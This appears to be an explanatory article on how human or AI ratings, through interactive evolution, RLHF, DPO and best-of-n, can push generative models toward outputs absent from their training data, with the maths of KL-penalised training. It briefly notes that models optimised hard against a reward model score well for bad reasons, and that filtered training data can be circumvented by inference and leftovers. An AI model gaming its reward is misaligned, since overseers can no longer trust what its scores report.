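# How rater populations can steer generative models toward content absent from training data

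## How human ratings change what a generative model produces

A generative model is a computer program that produces new pictures, text, music or other material after training on a large collection of existing examples. Training pushes the model to imitate these examples, so they largely determine what it produces. If people pick the outputs they like, and their picks shape the next batch or the model itself, the outputs start to reflect their taste as well as the training data. The people whose choices, votes or scores count in this way make up a rater pool, which may be one person, a few dozen contractors or millions of chatbot users.

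The two most important methods are interactive evolution and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In interactive evolution, people pick outputs they like, and the system mutates and recombines them to make the next batch. In RLHF, developers train the model itself to produce outputs that people prefer, usually with the help of a second model that predicts those preferences. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF moves language models beyond reproducing the distribution of their training data, towards text that people rate more highly. How far either method can move outputs beyond the training data is harder to say, and depends a good deal on how the method works.

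### What a generative model learns from data

A generative model learns roughly which outputs are common, rare or almost absent in its data. A language model learns this from text, by being trained to predict what comes next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, just after its training on web text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and eventually to plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Its training had not required it to answer questions, so it continued the prompt as if it were part of a web page.

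Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do something similar with pictures, and they make it easy to see where a person can intervene. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a picture, either from the training set or from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell real pictures from generated ones more accurately and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator err. The paper proves that if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator always reaches its optimum, the generator's pictures eventually follow exactly the distribution of the training pictures, and the discriminator can do no better than output one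 half every time. Real networks fall short of this, but training pushes them toward it and does not reward pictures for being unlike the data.

Each possible list of input numbers is a point in the generator's latent space, and the generator assigns a picture to every point. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on a little over 3 million pictures of bedrooms. Their generator takes 100 numbers and returns a picture 64 pixels square. When they moved in small steps from one random point to another, the pictures changed gradually, and each still looked plausibly like a bedroom. A room without a window slowly acquired a giant one, and something like a television turned into a window. Nearby points therefore give similar pictures. Some directions also correspond to visible features. In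 a model trained on faces, moving along a straight line changed the pose of the head.

The pictures were new in at least a modest sense, though they all showed bedrooms. Sudden jumps along the path would have suggested that the generator had memorised photographs, and Radford and colleagues had removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the training set to make memorising less likely.

### One round of interactive evolution

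Interactive evolution gives a person a say in the result, unlike drawing points at random, and it is almost three decades older than GANs. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program to go with his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numbers that he called genes. *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (Dawkins, 2015) describes a screen showing a parent and fourteen offspring, whose genes could be slightly higher or lower than the parent's. The user clicked on one of the offspring, which moved to the centre and produced its own offspring. Bullock (2006), who counts nine drawings a round, describes the figures as coming to reflect the user's taste.

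Dawkins wanted to demonstrate cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the winners of the last so that small steps add up. He bred figures resembling insects and flowers from a start that looked nothing like them. The London Review of Books' review of *The Blind Watchmaker* calls "genetic space" central to the demonstration. This space of nine numbers is a small precursor of a GAN's latent space, and it limited what he could breed. To expand it, Dawkins later had to program in seven more genes that selection had not produced, including genes for segmented bodies and several kinds of symmetry. The range of creatures he could breed then grew dramatically.

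The computer artist Karl Sims ran into the same limits. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), he grew three-dimensional plants from 21 numbers. The user chose one or two plants from a small batch, and the program bred new ones from them by mutation and recombination. Mutation changed some of the numbers at random. In Sims's typical setting, each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a one-in-five chance of moving by up to 0.4. Recombination mixed two parents, most often by copying each number from one or the other at even odds. Acceptable plants usually took 5 to 20 rounds. But Sims complained that a fixed list of numbers sets firm limits on what can ever appear, and for his abstract images he evolved mathematical formulas instead. A mutation could wrap a formula inside a new function, adding parameters that the original never had. His 1993 installation *Genetic Images* let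 a crowd of visitors choose pictures by where they stood.

In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018), Bontrager, Lin and colleagues replaced the hand-written drawing program with a GAN. They trained separate generators for faces, shoes and chairs, each taking 20 numbers as input. In the first round with the face generator, the system draws 20 random lists of numbers and shows the resulting faces. The user selects the faces with something worth keeping, say three faces, one for its hair, one for its pose and one for its jaw. The system keeps those three lists and makes fifteen children, each from two of the lists, taking every number at random from one parent or the other. Each of the eighteen lists then has an even chance of a mutation, which adds random noise to its numbers. The user sets the strength of the noise with a slider, from zero to as large as the numbers themselves. Finally, the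 system adds two new random lists, so that features missing from the selected faces keep appearing, and shows the 20 resulting faces for the next round.

Users steer largely through recombination, because they can pick a face that is wrong in most respects and hope that its one good feature turns up in a child. However, mutated and recombined lists drift away from the random lists used to train the generator, and Bontrager and colleagues suspect that this is why long runs produce more and more visual flaws. Only the 20 numbers in each list evolve, while the generator stays unchanged.

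### One round of RLHF

People quickly tire of judging pictures. One person can judge perhaps a few hundred in a sitting, and the next person starts over. In 1991, Sims imagined saving the choices people make over many evolutions and building a system that learns from them what makes an image successful, then generates more such images. He called this a difficult challenge. RLHF does something very similar, mostly with text.

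Preference training starts from an existing model, called the base model. For a chatbot, this is usually a model that has learned from web text and then from a smaller set of written questions and answers, so that it answers questions where the raw model would ramble. In one prompt, which Lambert uses to illustrate style, someone is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Developers sample two answers from the model. One tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that the panic is normal and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. A rater reads both and clicks on the better one. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when several raters judge the same pair, developers have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. The majority verdict does not record the dissenting votes.

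Next the developers fit a reward model to these verdicts. It is typically a language model altered to output a single score for any prompt and answer. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The predicted chance that a rater would prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, and it rises as the preferred answer's lead grows. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, so raters don't have to judge everything. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, used 33,000 prompts.

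The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, optimising hard against it tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the base model's. The larger the penalty's weight, β, the closer the model stays to the base model and the less it can change to raise its score.

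When asked about the president in 2006, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Lambert attributes this short answer to RLHF and the other training now used with it, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It changes the model's weights directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In practice it often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the freed probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training comparisons, so no rater would have voted for them. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback gives developers less information per click than a comparison, because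 the user judges only one answer, but anyone who uses the product can provide it.

As of 2026, human raters supply only part of the training signal. Lambert describes recipes in which automatic checks of mathematics or code provide the reward, and says that most popular datasets for methods like DPO now contain judgments from a strong AI model instead of a person. Ratings steer a generative model in the same way whether they come from people or AI models, but AI raters may have very different preferences and blind spots from human ones.

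### Changing the input and changing the weights

Interactive evolution usually changes only the input to a fixed generator, whereas RLHF changes the model's weights. A session with the face generator produces one list of 20 numbers and leaves the generator unchanged for the next user. RLHF changes the model for everyone, so a small pool of raters can affect, for better or worse, even the answers to questions that resemble nothing the raters saw.

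Picking among a fixed generator's pictures and RLHF also differ in what they could add, at least in principle. Picking may find a face that random sampling would almost never produce, but only one the generator could already draw. RLHF can make a rare answer common. Developers often repeat the whole procedure, with raters judging fresh samples from the newly trained model, which makes it another case of cumulative selection, this time acting on the model's weights. An answer that once appeared in one sample out of a thousand may then appear in one out of ten, and raters may start to see variations on it that were previously too rare to come up.

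A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one that raters, or a reward model in their place, score highest. It involves no retraining or repeated rounds, so the ratings affect which output the user receives but don't change the model, and no output builds on one selected earlier.

### Data filtering

Some developers try to control what a model can produce by filtering its training data, removing chosen material so that the model does not learn it. A developer worried about biological weapons might run an automatic classifier over the collected web pages and discard those that explain how to make a virus more dangerous, while keeping ordinary biology. Developers who filter hope that they will not have to guard knowledge the model never learned. Filtering differs from suppressing something a model has already learned. Radford and colleagues marked the windows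 by hand in some of the bedroom images their model had generated, found 200 internal features associated with windows and switched those features off. The model mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. But it had still learned to draw windows, and turning the features back on would have restored them. If the training data had included no photographs with windows, there would presumably have been nothing to restore. In practice, filters let some material through, and the data they keep may contain clues to what they removed.

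Raters judge a model's outputs after its training data has been filtered. They might still lead the model to produce content that the filter removed or that the data never contained. This is open to doubt because raters choose only among outputs from a model shaped by the filtered data. Dawkins's biomorphs are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He gave his program no pictures of insects, yet he bred insect shapes from it through a series of small choices. The gene for segments, however, did not come from this breeding.

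## What "absent from the training data" can mean

Dawkins's insects were absent from his program's data in the plainest way, since it had no data. Modern generators learn from millions of pictures or trillions of words, and an output can be absent from all that material in at least five senses:

- It has no exact copy there. No training picture matches it pixel for pixel, or no training text word for word.
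- It is a new combination of familiar parts. The training pictures include blue circles and red triangles, but no blue triangle.
- It is a new kind of object, as when a generator that has seen only human faces draws a cat.
- It is a new fact, such as the winner of an election that took place after the developers had collected the data.
- It shows a new skill or disposition. A language model might solve a type of problem that no training text solves, or flatter its users more consistently than any writer it learned from.

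Almost every output of a generative model lacks an exact copy in the training data, although models sometimes repeat famous passages or much-copied pictures. The bedrooms that Radford and colleagues generated were colour pictures 64 pixels square, which consist of 12,288 values each. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has nearly 30,000 digits, while the training set held about 3 million pictures. Most of the possible pictures look like static, but moving a curtain by one pixel is enough to make a new picture of a bedroom. Most long sentences have also never been written before. Saying that raters led a model to content absent from its data therefore means very little if the content only lacked an exact copy there.

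New combinations are nearly as easy to get. *Interpolating GANs to Scaffold Autotelic Creativity* (Epstein, Boulais and colleagues, 2020) describes a website where the public bred hybrid animals from 396 categories. These categories give 78,210 pairs and about 3 billion pairings of those pairs.

Whether something counts as a new kind of object or a new combination of familiar parts depends on how small those parts may be. A cat is a new kind of object for a model trained only on human faces, but the training data already contains eyes, hair and curved outlines, so a cat could also count as a new combination of these.

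Facts raise a different problem, because a model can produce a correct answer without any information that it is correct. Suppose the four-digit code of a certain safe appears nowhere in a language model's training data. The model can still produce any four digits, so with no clue it will give the right code about once in 10,000 tries. A rater who knows the code could approve only the correct answer, and training could then make the model give it every time. The model could already produce those digits, but the information that they open the safe came from the rater.

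A disposition is often a matter of how frequently a model does something, so it can be new even when the training data contains examples of the behavior. The habit of giving short answers in Tülu 3, a chatbot built on Llama 3.1, was new in the sense that no large body of web text has only short answers to questions, although the text behind Llama 3.1 surely contained many of them.

### Improbable and impossible outputs

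"Not in the data" describes a training set, but an output's probability, and whether it is possible, depend on the model and how people use it. A model's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero, and any output outside it is impossible for that model. Ratings can make an improbable output common, but the standard methods cannot make an impossible one appear.

A language model gives almost every text a nonzero probability. At each step it computes a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero. Some products then cut off the least likely words, which makes certain texts impossible until someone changes the setting. But a very small probability can be just as much of an obstacle in practice. If a correct argument needs 50 unusual steps in a row, and the model takes each one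 time in ten, the whole argument appears once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so no rater will ever see it even though it is inside the model's support.

Image generators can have firmer limits, which Kamb and Ganguli (2024) work out exactly for a small example in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. The training set is two pictures, one all black and one all white, and an idealised generator can compare only patches three pixels square with them. Every pixel of a finished picture must then be black or white and match the majority colour of the patch around it. The generator can therefore produce a broad black stripe on white, although neither training picture contains a stripe. It can't produce a single black pixel on white, which is also absent from the training data, because eight of the nine pixels in that patch are white.

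### How generators draw unseen combinations

Kamb and Ganguli wanted to explain why diffusion models, now the standard type of image generator, produce anything new. Developers train these models by adding random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise is left, and teaching a network to undo the steps. To generate a picture, the network starts from fresh noise and removes it bit by bit. For a finite set of training pictures, the best possible direction in which to change a noisy picture x has an exact formula:

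s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√a · xᵢ − x) / (1 − a)

Here xᵢ is a training picture, a is a number that falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, and wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of xᵢ. Every training picture pulls x towards a dimmed copy of itself, and the most likely source pulls hardest. As x moves closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows and its pull strengthens, until x becomes an exact copy. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data, and anything original in its pictures comes from learning the task imperfectly.

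The networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied fail at it in two systematic ways. They compute each spot in the picture only from its surroundings, and they treat a patch the same way wherever it lies. When Kamb and Ganguli put both limits into the formula, the weights apply to patches instead of whole pictures. Each patch can then come from any position in any training picture, which produces a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

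The theory predicts individual pictures well. Given the same starting noise, its output matched that of trained networks with a median r² (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.9 or higher on handwritten digits, clothes, faces and small photographs. It even reproduced their mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each spot responds to an area less than about five pixels across, so each trouser leg forms independently of how many others there are. The fit was looser, at 0.77, for a network with attention, the component that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. A theory of pure copying scored only 0.48 on the same pictures. Large commercial generators rely heavily on attention and text prompts, so patch mosaics probably explain only part of their output.

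Combining whole properties, such as a colour and a shape, takes more than fitting patches together. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on labelled pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Each label gave the object's shape, colour and size, and the training set covered four of the eight combinations. The model first learned the combinations it had seen. By around the 20th pass through the data, it could also draw unseen combinations that differed from a training combination in one property. It learned to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two, rather suddenly at around the 40th pass.

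Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple calculation. If a combination needs n separate abilities, and the model has a chance p of learning each one at each training step, its chance of having them all after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, the model has a 41% chance of having learned a single ability after five steps and an 88% chance after twenty. For three abilities together, the chances are 7% and 68%.

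When trained on a less helpful set of four combinations, the same model associated small size with triangles and drew small triangles when the label called for small circles. Further training on one of the missing combinations did not correct this, and adding either of two others made the model forget things it had learned earlier. Large models can be uneven too. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when Okawa and colleagues asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training data contained no pandas of different colours.

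A model can also have an ability that its ordinary outputs never show. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. In some of the five training runs, the plain label worked after about 8,000 steps, and in others it never worked. But from about 6,000 steps onward, the model in every run drew small blue circles if the researchers exaggerated the blue in the label or adjusted the model's internal numbers. Before that point, neither method worked. In a similar experiment with photographs of celebrities, the training data had no women with hats. After 2 million steps, the model still did not draw them on request, but it did when the researchers adjusted its internal numbers. A rater who saw only the model's responses to ordinary requests might easily have concluded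 that it couldn't draw such pictures.

### How far recombination reaches

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of where this ability ends. It used small models trained from scratch on simple shapes, so that everything each model had seen was known. Models given 75% of the possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours drew every remaining pairing correctly. Models got roughly 40% of the unseen pairings right when each shape had appeared in about two colours, and all of them right when it had appeared in six or more, but showing the same pairings more often brought no consistent gain. One pair of properties, shape and number, gave poor results however many pairings the models saw, mostly because the models drew objects that touched and merged.

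The models were much worse at going beyond the range of a property seen in training. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Eight times as much training data did not extend the range. Models trained on two to seven circles succeeded only about half the time when they had to draw none, one, eight or nine. With rotated arrows, the outcome depended largely on the random starting point, which was the only difference between the ten training runs. Four runs handled every unseen angle, while three failed badly at the angles farthest from the training range. Knowing what is missing from the data is therefore not enough to predict what a particular model can draw.

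These limits apply to a single round of training. If raters kept choosing the largest circles and the developer retrained the model on their choices, the range might widen a few pixels at a time, as cumulative selection would suggest. Sethi and colleagues used no raters, so their experiments didn't test this.

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, studied why some models can draw more objects than any training picture contained while others cannot. The successful models had learned a local rule, in which each part of the picture depends on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the instructions. When Bradley forced a failing model to follow such a rule, it succeeded too. The training pictures were therefore sufficient, and the limit in that case came from how the model had organised what it learned.

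None of this shows a model inventing a basic element that its training data lacked. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, a 2026 paper, proposes a method for building unseen combinations from elements a model has already learned, and leaves new elements to future work. It also suggests that the training data of large models may contain so many basic elements that much of what looks absent from it is a new combination of them. That seems plausible, and it makes new combinations the most important of the five senses for large models, at least for images.

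### Cats from a generator of faces

*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) appears to go much further. It shows that a StyleGAN trained only on photographs of human faces can reproduce images of cats, dogs, cars and paintings.

StyleGAN normally feeds the same list of 512 numbers into each of its 18 layers. Abdal and colleagues gave each layer its own list, which gave them 9,216 numbers to adjust. To match a photograph, their search program generated a picture, measured how much it differed from the photograph in its pixels and in features detected by an image classifier, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After 5,000 such steps, which took less than seven minutes, the generator produced a recognisable copy. Copies of cats and cars were somewhat worse than those of faces but still fairly good.

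The generator contributed something to the cat image, though that doesn't mean it contained the cat all along. The photographs had about 3 million pixel values each, far too many to store directly in 9,216 numbers, and the same search gave poor results on a network with random weights. Training on faces had evidently given StyleGAN edges, colours and textures that also suit other subjects.

But there is little sign that the face generator had learned anything about cats or cars. Abdal and colleagues tried blending pairs of reproduced pictures by moving gradually from one set of numbers to the other. When both pictures were faces, every intermediate picture was a convincing face. When both showed the same non-human subject, the blend broke down, and when they showed different subjects, the outlines of human faces appeared. They suspect that the early layers still build something like a face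 and that the later layers paint over it. They conclude that any picture can go into the extended space but only faces have a meaningful place there. StyleGANs trained on cats or cars also gave worse reproductions than the face generator did, so success at copying a cat is a poor measure of what a generator has learned about cats.

In the latent space, the numbers for the reproduced faces lay about 31 units from the average face, those for the cats about 71, and those for the paintings more than 100. StyleGAN also never receives 18 different lists in ordinary use. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* that an unrestrained search of this kind tends to end up in regions the generator would not normally reach, where small edits often spoil the picture. The network can therefore produce the cat if someone chooses its inputs freely, but producing it is effectively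 impossible in normal use.

A search restricted to ordinary inputs is less successful. *Inspirational Adversarial Image Generation* (Rozière, Riviere and colleagues, 2019) used a different face generator and adjusted only its usual 512 input numbers. Matching pixels alone, which tends to give blurry pictures, produced a rough likeness of Casimir, a dinosaur from French children's television.

The cat image therefore came mostly from the search, which copied a finished photograph and measured its error across the whole picture at every step. People who pick their favourites from a screen provide far less guidance. They could lead a face generator to a cat only if it offered them pictures slightly more catlike than the last and they noticed the difference.

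### Inference from the remaining data

It is hard to remove content by removing documents, because a model can combine what remains in new ways or draw inferences from it. If a developer deletes every picture of a blue triangle but keeps other triangles and other blue shapes, a model may still learn to draw blue triangles. Or suppose the developer deletes every sentence that gives Marie Curie's age at death. If the remaining text says that she was born in November 1867 and died in July 1934, a model that can subtract dates can work out that she was 66. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete the dates, and then any documents from which the dates can be inferred.

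By contrast, if nothing else in the data depends on the safe's code, deleting the few documents that mention it removes it, and the model can only guess. Most dangerous technical knowledge probably falls between these cases. Some details are arbitrary or known only from experiment, while others follow from textbook principles for anyone able to combine them.

A model may fail to make an inference that is possible in principle. Findings by Sethi and colleagues suggest that removing a broad range of related material hinders such inferences more than removing one item. Their models had to combine a size with a position. On combinations they had not seen, models trained on 75% of the combinations got the size right almost every time, while those trained on 25% got it right less than half the time.

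A few leftover examples can undo much of this work. In Okawa and colleagues' experiments, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colours, though learning to change shapes took more. They argue that a filter might not need to be perfect if it keeps the number of examples below such a threshold. But the threshold differed even between two simple properties in one toy model, and a developer would have to know it in advance for whatever they wanted to remove.

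### Checking whether something is absent

The usual way to check whether a generated picture is new is a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the training pictures closest to it. The simplest version adds up the differences between pixels. Rozière and colleagues point out that this measure is unreliable when a picture is shifted, rotated or lit differently, so a training picture moved a few pixels can pass as new. Comparing features from an image classifier helps, but pictures that are close by such a measure don't always look similar to people. When Rozière and colleagues searched for generated clothes that resembled a given photograph, the method that usually scored best on their numerical measure produced the picture people found most similar only 12% of the time, compared with 41% for a method with worse scores. Comparing whole pictures also misses copied parts. A picture of a black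 stripe on white is far from both an all-black and an all-white picture, though nearly every small patch of it appears in one or the other.

For text, developers can search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the output. This catches direct copying but misses paraphrases and translations. It would also find no match for Curie's age in a text that gave only her dates, and it can wrongly flag stock phrases as copied.

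A third possible check is likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to an output. It requires no access to the training data, but it doesn't measure whether the output appeared there. An ordinary sentence can be likely even if it never appeared in the data, and an odd one that appeared once may be very unlikely. GANs provide a likelihood only for the numbers used to generate a picture, not for the picture itself, and that likelihood can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found two sets of numbers that gave almost the same picture, one in a well-used region of the latent space and one far outside it.

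Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of commercial models. Sethi and colleagues note that one cannot use scores on such models to distinguish real generalisation from the recall of familiar patterns. So, like Okawa and colleagues, they trained their own models on data they had made. This makes the absence certain but limits the evidence to small models and simple shapes.

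## The mathematics of how far ratings can move a model

Toy models show what a network can recombine before anyone rates its outputs. We can partly calculate how much further ratings could take it, because RLHF with a KL penalty has an exact optimal solution. Real training only approximates that solution, but the solution explains how β limits the change and underlies a common argument that ratings cannot give a model anything it lacked.

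### The ideal result of RLHF

Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

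The logarithms are natural ones. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. RLHF tries to maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

To find the best π, define a reweighted version of the base model:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of this definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put that into J, the base model's probabilities cancel, which leaves the identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses:

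J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, which Lambert also shows with a longer derivation. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of the base model.

Ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, however high or low those rewards are. If one answer's reward is higher by d, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(d/β).

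### What β allows

An answer that has probability zero under the base model still has probability zero after training, because zero times any factor is zero. The penalty also rules out giving such an answer any probability, since the divergence would then be infinite.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can also make any other answer at most e^(1/β) times as probable as it was. The factor e^(r/β) then lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Z is an average of these factors, so it is at least 1, and dividing by it cannot raise a probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a general version of this upper bound for bounded rewards, along with a corresponding lower bound, and concludes that this kind of training reweights answers the base model already supports.

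The ceiling is about 2.7 when β is 1, but 22,026 when β is 0.1 and 485 million when β is 0.05. Suppose a target answer has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the target's weight is 0.022, compared with almost exactly 1 for all other answers combined, so its new probability is about 2%. At β = 0.05, its weight is 485 and its probability is about 99.8%. Its probability is 50% at β ≈ 0.072.

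The change is abrupt because making the target nearly certain requires a divergence of about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The resulting penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the reward of 1, but it falls to 0.69 at β = 0.05, where the reward outweighs it.

Moderate changes to the probability of a rare answer require comparatively little divergence. Raising the target's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred takes a divergence of only 0.08. A small total divergence is therefore no evidence that a particular rare output has stayed rare.

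### Resetting the reference model

A developer can also use the trained model as the base model for another round of training. In the example, the first round at β = 0.1 raises the target's odds from one in a million to 0.022. The second multiplies them by 22,026 again, giving odds of 485 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%, the same as a single round at β = 0.05. In general, K ideal rounds at β, each using the previous round's model as its base, are equivalent to one round at β/K, so the ceiling limits each round but not the whole process. Answers with probability zero stay at zero.

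Repeated rounds of training can move a model past the ceiling of e^(1/β) only if developers reset the penalty's reference model between rounds. In the procedure that Kang analyses, developers collect new ratings on the latest model in every round but always measure the penalty against the original base model, so the ceiling applies however many rounds they run.

This equivalence does not quite hold in real training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that lowered β to β/i in round i, which in theory gives the same result. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. The paper suggests this is because a reset keeps the model close to answers on which the reward model worked well in the previous round, which a smaller β alone does not do.

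### Outputs that never appear in the samples

The formula applies the reward to every possible answer, including those the model has not yet given. In practice, the algorithm learns from samples. If a developer draws 100,000 answers in a round, a target with a probability of one in a million appears 0.1 times on average, and about nine rounds in ten do not contain it. Every answer in such a round has a reward of 0, so there is nothing to reinforce. The target's probability doesn't reach 2%, and the model starts the next round almost unchanged.

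Pools of samples for a single prompt are usually smaller than this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximated the exponential tilt with 8,192 answers per prompt, which would include the one-in-a-million target less than 1% of the time. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that if correct answers have probability p, giving them most of the probability takes on the order of 1/p samples. Training longer on a stored set of samples cannot make up for correct answers missing from it.

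A single appearance is often not enough either. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes training needs in small language models trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer opens it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. A scripted player generated the training games, so the researchers could control how often the games included a switch to the hammer in time.

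They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward from the game itself for leaving the room. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed. When the original games included the switch in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, the model learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When they included it in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. In those runs, using the key kept earning rewards, and training reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

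The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted which runs would succeed, and the researchers could compute it before training. Runs had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch when about 10 such groups were expected, an even chance at 35 and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. The number of attempts alone predicted much less, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. No run had previously learned the switch at 1 in 232, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many attempts.

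The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a lower learning rate could double or triple it. If a similar threshold applied to the one-in-a-million target, a developer would need tens of millions of samples.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has the same limit, even though it involves no training. If the target is the highest-rated answer, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n draws. This raises its probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p, so reaching an output of probability p takes about 1/p draws. For a target with a probability of one in a million, 100,000 draws give a 9.5% chance of success, a million give 63% and three million give 95%.

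The distance from the base model also has a bound:

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers had treated it as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula is accurate when each output is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, as with long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of models, including image generators.

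Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable, so best-of-1,000 has the same ceiling as ideal RLHF at β ≈ 0.145. Lowering β to 0.05 means changing one setting, but best-of-n would need 485 million draws per answer to reach the same ceiling.

### Cumulative selection

All these figures describe a single jump from the base model to the target. Cumulative selection reaches the target in steps, with training after each one. The earlier argument of 50 unusual steps appears complete once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, because the model takes each correct step one time in ten. If raters can reward a correct first step, the model needs about ten attempts to produce one, and training can then make that step routine. Each later step takes about ten more attempts, for roughly 500 in total. With s steps, each of probability q, the expected number of attempts falls from 1/qˢ to s/q.

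The safe with a four-digit code works the same way. If a rater confirms each correct digit, instead of only approving or rejecting whole codes, the model needs only about 40 guesses, even if it keeps no record of wrong guesses.

This works only if every step improves the rating. If half a correct argument looks worse to raters than a finished but wrong one, selection removes the half-finished argument before anyone can build on it. Dawkins could breed insects because he noticed and liked the small improvements along the way.

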